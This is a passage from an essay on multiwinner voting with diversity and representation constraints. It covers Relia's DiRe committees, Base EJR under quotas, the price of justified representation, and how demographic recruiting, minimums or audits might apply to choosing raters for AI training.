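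How hard it is to find that group depends on the attributes. If a committee's score is the sum of its members' scores, a fast method exists for minimums on two separate attributes, such as gender and seniority. Categories that nest, such as countries within continents, are also manageable. But if the organisers may accept any set of numbers for each category, such as "none or three", the problem is NP-hard even with two separate attributes, so no known method can quickly tell in every case whether any committee qualifies.

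### Adding the voters' side

Relia (2021), in *DiRe Committee*, added representation constraints to this model. "DiRe" stands for diverse and representative. The organisers proceed as follows:

1. They sort the candidates by one or more attributes and set a minimum number of winners for each category.
2. They sort the voters by attributes of their own, which may differ from the candidates'. For each population of voters, they work out which k candidates would win if only its members voted.
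3. They set a minimum number of winners who must come from each population's list of k.
4. Among the committees that meet every minimum, they choose the one with the highest score from all voters.

Demographics thus determine who belongs to a population, and votes determine whom it can claim.

In Relia's smallest example, four voters choose a committee of two from four candidates. Candidates c1 and c2 are men, and c3 and c4 are women. Three voters from California rank them c1, c2, c3, c4, and one from Illinois ranks them c4, c2, c3, c1. A first place earns three points, a second place two and a third place one. Each state's list contains its two highest-scoring candidates, so California's list is c1 and c2, and Illinois's is c4 and c2. The committee must include a man, a woman and at least one candidate from each state's list.

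| Committee | Score | A man and a woman | A name from each list |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1, c2 | 17 | No | Yes |
| c1, c3 | 13 | Yes | No |
| c1, c4 | 12 | Yes | Yes |
| c2, c3 | 12 | Yes | Yes |
| c2, c4 | 11 | Yes | Yes |
| c3, c4 | 7 | No | No |

The constraints lower the best possible score from 17 to 12. Relia gives c2 and c3 as the winners, but the pair c1 and c4 has the same score. Electing c2 and c3 gives every voter her second and third choices, while electing c1 and c4 gives every voter her first and last choices.

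After a small change, no committee can meet both promises, although each can be met alone. California has three of the four voters, which amounts to one and a half seats. If the organisers round this up and promise California two candidates from its list, c1 and c2 must both win, and no seat is left for a woman.

A population's list can also mislead. The southern-young approve only four candidates, so a list of five must include someone none of them approves. If that person is a1, electing her would satisfy a minimum of one. The organisers should therefore count only candidates approved by someone in the population. Even then, d1 would qualify with the support of five of the 20.

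### How often the constraints can be met

Representation constraints on voter attributes make finding the best committee hard sooner than diversity constraints on candidate attributes do. When a committee's score is the sum of its members' scores, minimums on one or two candidate attributes are easy to handle, but three make the problem NP-hard. A single voter attribute makes it NP-hard even without diversity constraints. *On the Complexity of Finding a Diverse and Representative Committee* (Relia, 2022) shows that the problem is also hard with at least one attribute of each kind. These results matter mainly for large committees. With five seats and 11 candidates, there are only 462 possible committees, and a computer can check them all.

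Relia tested a search method on synthetic elections with 100 voters, 50 candidates and six seats. The method ran out of time on 19 per cent of 525 elections, compared with 94 per cent for brute force. As the number of attributes rose, fewer elections had any committee that met all the constraints. When there was such a committee and only one attribute, its score was close to the best score possible without constraints. In the worst combinations of three or four attributes, it was only 43 to 49 per cent of that best score.

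These figures probably exaggerate the difficulty, because Relia drew the minimums at random, so the minimums for one attribute could add up to more seats than the committee had. When the minimums for each candidate attribute added up to less than the committee size, all but one election had a solution.

Relia also used two real datasets. In the first, 26 countries ranked ten Eurovision Song Contest songs, and the task was to pick five. Requiring a song from each region kept 97 per cent of the best score, requiring one in each language kept 88 per cent, and requiring both kept 82 per cent. In the second, the task was to pick 12 of 81 United Nations resolutions. Requiring two on each topic kept 99 per cent of the best score, as did requiring six that counted as significant votes, but no set of 12 could meet both requirements. Both requirements applied to the resolutions rather than the voters,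 so diversity constraints can conflict with one another even without representation constraints.

### Which voters bear the cost

When the synthetic elections could not meet every representation constraint, the smaller populations lost out disproportionately, even under rules designed for proportional representation. A population can also lose out when every constraint is met. *Fairly Allocating Utility in Constrained Multiwinner Elections* (Relia, 2022) gives an example with ten voters from California, nine from Illinois and four seats. The committee must include at least two men, two women, two white candidates, two black candidates and two names from each state's list.

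Eight candidates are standing, so a voter's first choice earns seven points and the last choice earns none. The table shows three committees that meet every constraint. Each state's column shows the total points each voter there would give the committee.

| Committee | Total score | Each Californian | Each Illinois voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1, c3, c6, c8 | 286 | 16 | 14 |
| c1, c3, c5, c8 | 285 | 15 | 15 |
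| c1, c3, c5, c7 | 284 | 14 | 16 |

The highest-scoring committee includes California's favourite, c1, but leaves out Illinois's favourite, c5. Replacing c6 with c5 gives each state its favourite and both states the same number of points, but lowers the total score by one point out of 286.

Relia considers three standards. The first is that each population's favourite wins, the second is that all populations get equal points, and the third is that they get equal points from the names on their own lists. The second committee meets the first and second standards, and the third committee meets the first and third. The organisers would have to choose between these two committees.

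All three standards treat a population as if it had one opinion. That is true of the Illinois voters in the example but not of the southern-young. Electing d1 could count as giving the southern-young their favourite, although 15 of the 20 did not approve her. A divided population can therefore look well served while most of its members get nothing. Relia's intersectional variant compares combined groups, such as black women and white men, which helps when the division follows a recorded attribute, but the southern-young share both recorded attributes and are still divided.

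### EJR when some seats are reserved

DiRe protects only the populations on its list. Other theorists have asked what EJR can still promise to unlisted groups when the committee must also obey quotas. *A Generalised Theory of Proportionality in Collective Decision Making* (2023) proposes a version called Base EJR, which some committee always satisfies. As *Proportional Committee Elections with Positive and Negative Votes* (2025) restates the test, a group S can claim ℓ winners if it passes against every partial committee T that the quotas allow. Either T has room for ℓ candidates on whom the group agrees, or the group is large enough that

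|S|/n > ℓ/(|T| + ℓ).

Suppose one of the five seats must go to a young southerner, and neither b1 nor b2 is one. If T consists of a1, a2, a3 and a4, only the reserved seat is left, and b1 cannot take it. Bloc B then loses its claim, because it has exactly 20 per cent of the voters and needs more than 1/(4 + 1), or 20 per cent. Without the reserved seat, b1 would fit unless T already had five members, so bloc B would need only more than a sixth of the voters. Bloc A keeps its claim to three winners because a5, a young southerner, can be one of the three and also fill the reserved seat.

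A quota can therefore raise the number of supporters that everyone else needs. Here, one more supporter would restore bloc B's claim. The organisers could still choose a committee that includes b1, but Base EJR would no longer require them to.

*A Generalised Theory* also offers a stronger guarantee, which can always be met if the constraints form a matroid. In a matroid, if one partial committee is smaller than another, someone from the larger one can always join it without making the quotas impossible to meet. Minimums for the categories of a single attribute have this property, but minimums on two attributes may not. Suppose a committee of two must include at least one woman and at least one southerner. A northern woman and a southern man meet these minimums, as do a northern man and a southern woman. But the northern man cannot join either member of the first pair, because the committee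 would have no southerner if he joined the northern woman and no woman if he joined the southern man.

*Proportional Committee Elections with Positive and Negative Votes* reports that the adapted versions of PAV and Phragmén's rule keep certain proportionality guarantees only when the constraints form a matroid. *Proportionality in Elections under Feasibility Constraints and Ranked Ballots* (2026) extends solid coalitions to elections with constraints, and warns that giving one group its winners may block candidates whom other voters care about. Organisers who want both quotas and a proportional guarantee would do best to limit the quotas to one attribute or to nested categories.

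### The price of a proportional guarantee

Proportional guarantees have drawbacks of their own, even without quotas. In *The Price of Justified Representation*, Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues (2021) measure two of them: the loss in total approvals, counting every voter's approval of every winner, and the loss in coverage, the number of voters who approve at least one winner. For each measure, the price is the best result without the guarantee divided by the best result with it.

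In the main example, we again assume that a5 is southern and young. We can calculate both costs, then add constraints for young southerners.

| Requirement | Most approvals possible | Most voters with a winner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 95 |
| JR | 260 | 95 |
| EJR | 260 | 85 |
| EJR and a young southern winner | 260 | 85 |
| EJR and a winner whom some young southerner approves | 205 | 85 |

JR lowers total approvals by 40 because it replaces bloc A's fifth winner, who has 60 approvals, with bloc B's first, who has 20. EJR doesn't lower the total further, but it reduces coverage because bloc A must get three winners, which leaves only one seat for a d-candidate. The diversity constraint reduces neither approvals nor coverage because bloc A already supports a5. The representation constraint lowers total approvals by another 55, since d1 has five supporters and the a-candidate she replaces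 has 60. But it raises coverage from 80 to 85 compared with the EJR committee that has the most approvals.

In the worst case, requiring JR cuts the winners' total approvals by a factor of about half the square root of the number of seats. Suppose 100 voters fill 100 seats. Ten voters approve the same 100 candidates, and each of the other 90 approves one candidate whom no one else approves. Electing the 100 shared candidates gives 1,000 approvals but leaves 90 voters without a winner they approve. JR requires a winner for each of those 90, which leaves ten seats for shared candidates and reduces the total to 190.

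Requiring JR never lowers the maximum possible coverage, but requiring EJR can lower it by up to a quarter. Suppose 20 voters fill ten seats. Ten of them approve the same five candidates, and each of the other ten approves only one candidate, whom nobody else approves. EJR requires electing all five shared candidates, which leaves five seats for the others, so at most 15 voters approve a winner. Without EJR, electing one shared candidate and nine of the others would cover 19 voters.

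The usual loss from requiring JR seems much smaller. Elkind and colleagues simulated elections with 100 voters, 100 candidates and ten seats. Requiring JR reduced total approvals by about 4 per cent when voters and candidates lay along a line, by 1.5 per cent when they lay on a plane, and not at all when voters approved candidates at random. They did not run the same test for EJR, and real electorates may differ.

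A loss in total approvals is also a weak objection to a proportional guarantee. In that total, a fifth approved winner for a voter in bloc A counts as much as a first for a voter in bloc B, and organisers who choose a proportional rule have usually decided that the fifth should count for less.

### Three places to use demographics

Organisers can use demographic categories to recruit voters, to reserve something in the result, or to check the result afterwards.

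| Design | What it repairs | What it leaves | Southern-young on the original ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruit by demographics, then combine by preferences | Too few of a group's members among the voters or raters | Groups whose members disagree | No winner they approve |
| Guarantee preference groups, with minimums for named groups | Named groups whose members disagree | Groups nobody listed, and minimums that conflict | A young southern winner, or a winner whom five of them approve |
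| Use demographics only to audit | Neglect that nobody had noticed | Any problem the organisers choose not to fix | No winner, but the organisers know |

Recruiting voters by demographics helps preference-based rules, which depend on group size and give skewed results if the voters don't match the population. In the earlier example, ten of 200 raters were young southerners, who should have made up 20 per cent. Suppose the developer selects five answers and all ten favour the same one. They hold 5 per cent of the influence but need 20 per cent to claim an answer. Giving each of them a weight of 4 raises their share to exactly 20 per cent, so they can claim it.

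That claim is easily lost. If one of the ten disagrees, the other nine hold only 18 per cent, and if the ten split evenly among four answers, weighting them gains them nothing. This design therefore suits AI training best when the developer can recruit many raters. The developer also needs a proportional method of combining their judgments, which sortition-weighted RLHF lacked.

A minimum number of seats for a named group is the only one of these devices that can guarantee the southern-young representation even if they don't agree on candidates. It is easiest to justify when it uses a seat that no preference group can claim, such as the fifth seat in the main example. If a5 is the only young southern candidate, the committee a1, a2, a5, b1, d1 meets both a diversity constraint and a representation constraint.

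Adding a second promise can require more winners than there are seats. Suppose the organisers also require two women, and the only women on the ballot are d1 and d2. Both would have to win alongside the three a-candidates and one b-candidate that EJR requires, which makes six winners for five seats. The organisers should therefore decide before the vote which promise takes priority. They should also keep the list of promises short, though a shorter list leaves out more of the groups whose members belong to two minorities.

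A minimum for members suits a committee that investigates problems, and a minimum for supporters suits one that mainly settles conflicts. A minimum for supporters could reasonably require that at least half the group support a candidate before that candidate counts as its choice. Candidate d1 would fail that test and candidate f would pass, so the organisers would have to reopen nominations instead of filling the seat with a token candidate.

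Auditing the result doesn't change the votes or the counting rule, so a false declaration of age or region can distort the audit's figures but can't directly win anyone a seat. The organisers can choose which groups to check after the vote, as long as they have recorded the relevant attributes.

The audit has to measure how well the winners serve each group of voters. The committee a1, a2, a3, a5, b1 would pass an audit that counted the winners' own attributes, because a5 is a young southerner. Counting the voters who support at least one winner would reveal that young southern voters are neglected. In a small group, a result due to chance can still look like neglect, as it can in subgroup audits of classifiers.

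If the vote was a trial, the organisers still have time to put f on the ballot instead of imposing a quota, but after a binding election the finding may come too late to help anyone until the next one. A developer that regularly retrains a model has the same opportunity before each round, when it can recruit more young southern raters or add questions about flooding. If the group still has no winner after open nominations and several rounds, the organisers have a good reason to add it to the short list for a guaranteed minimum.
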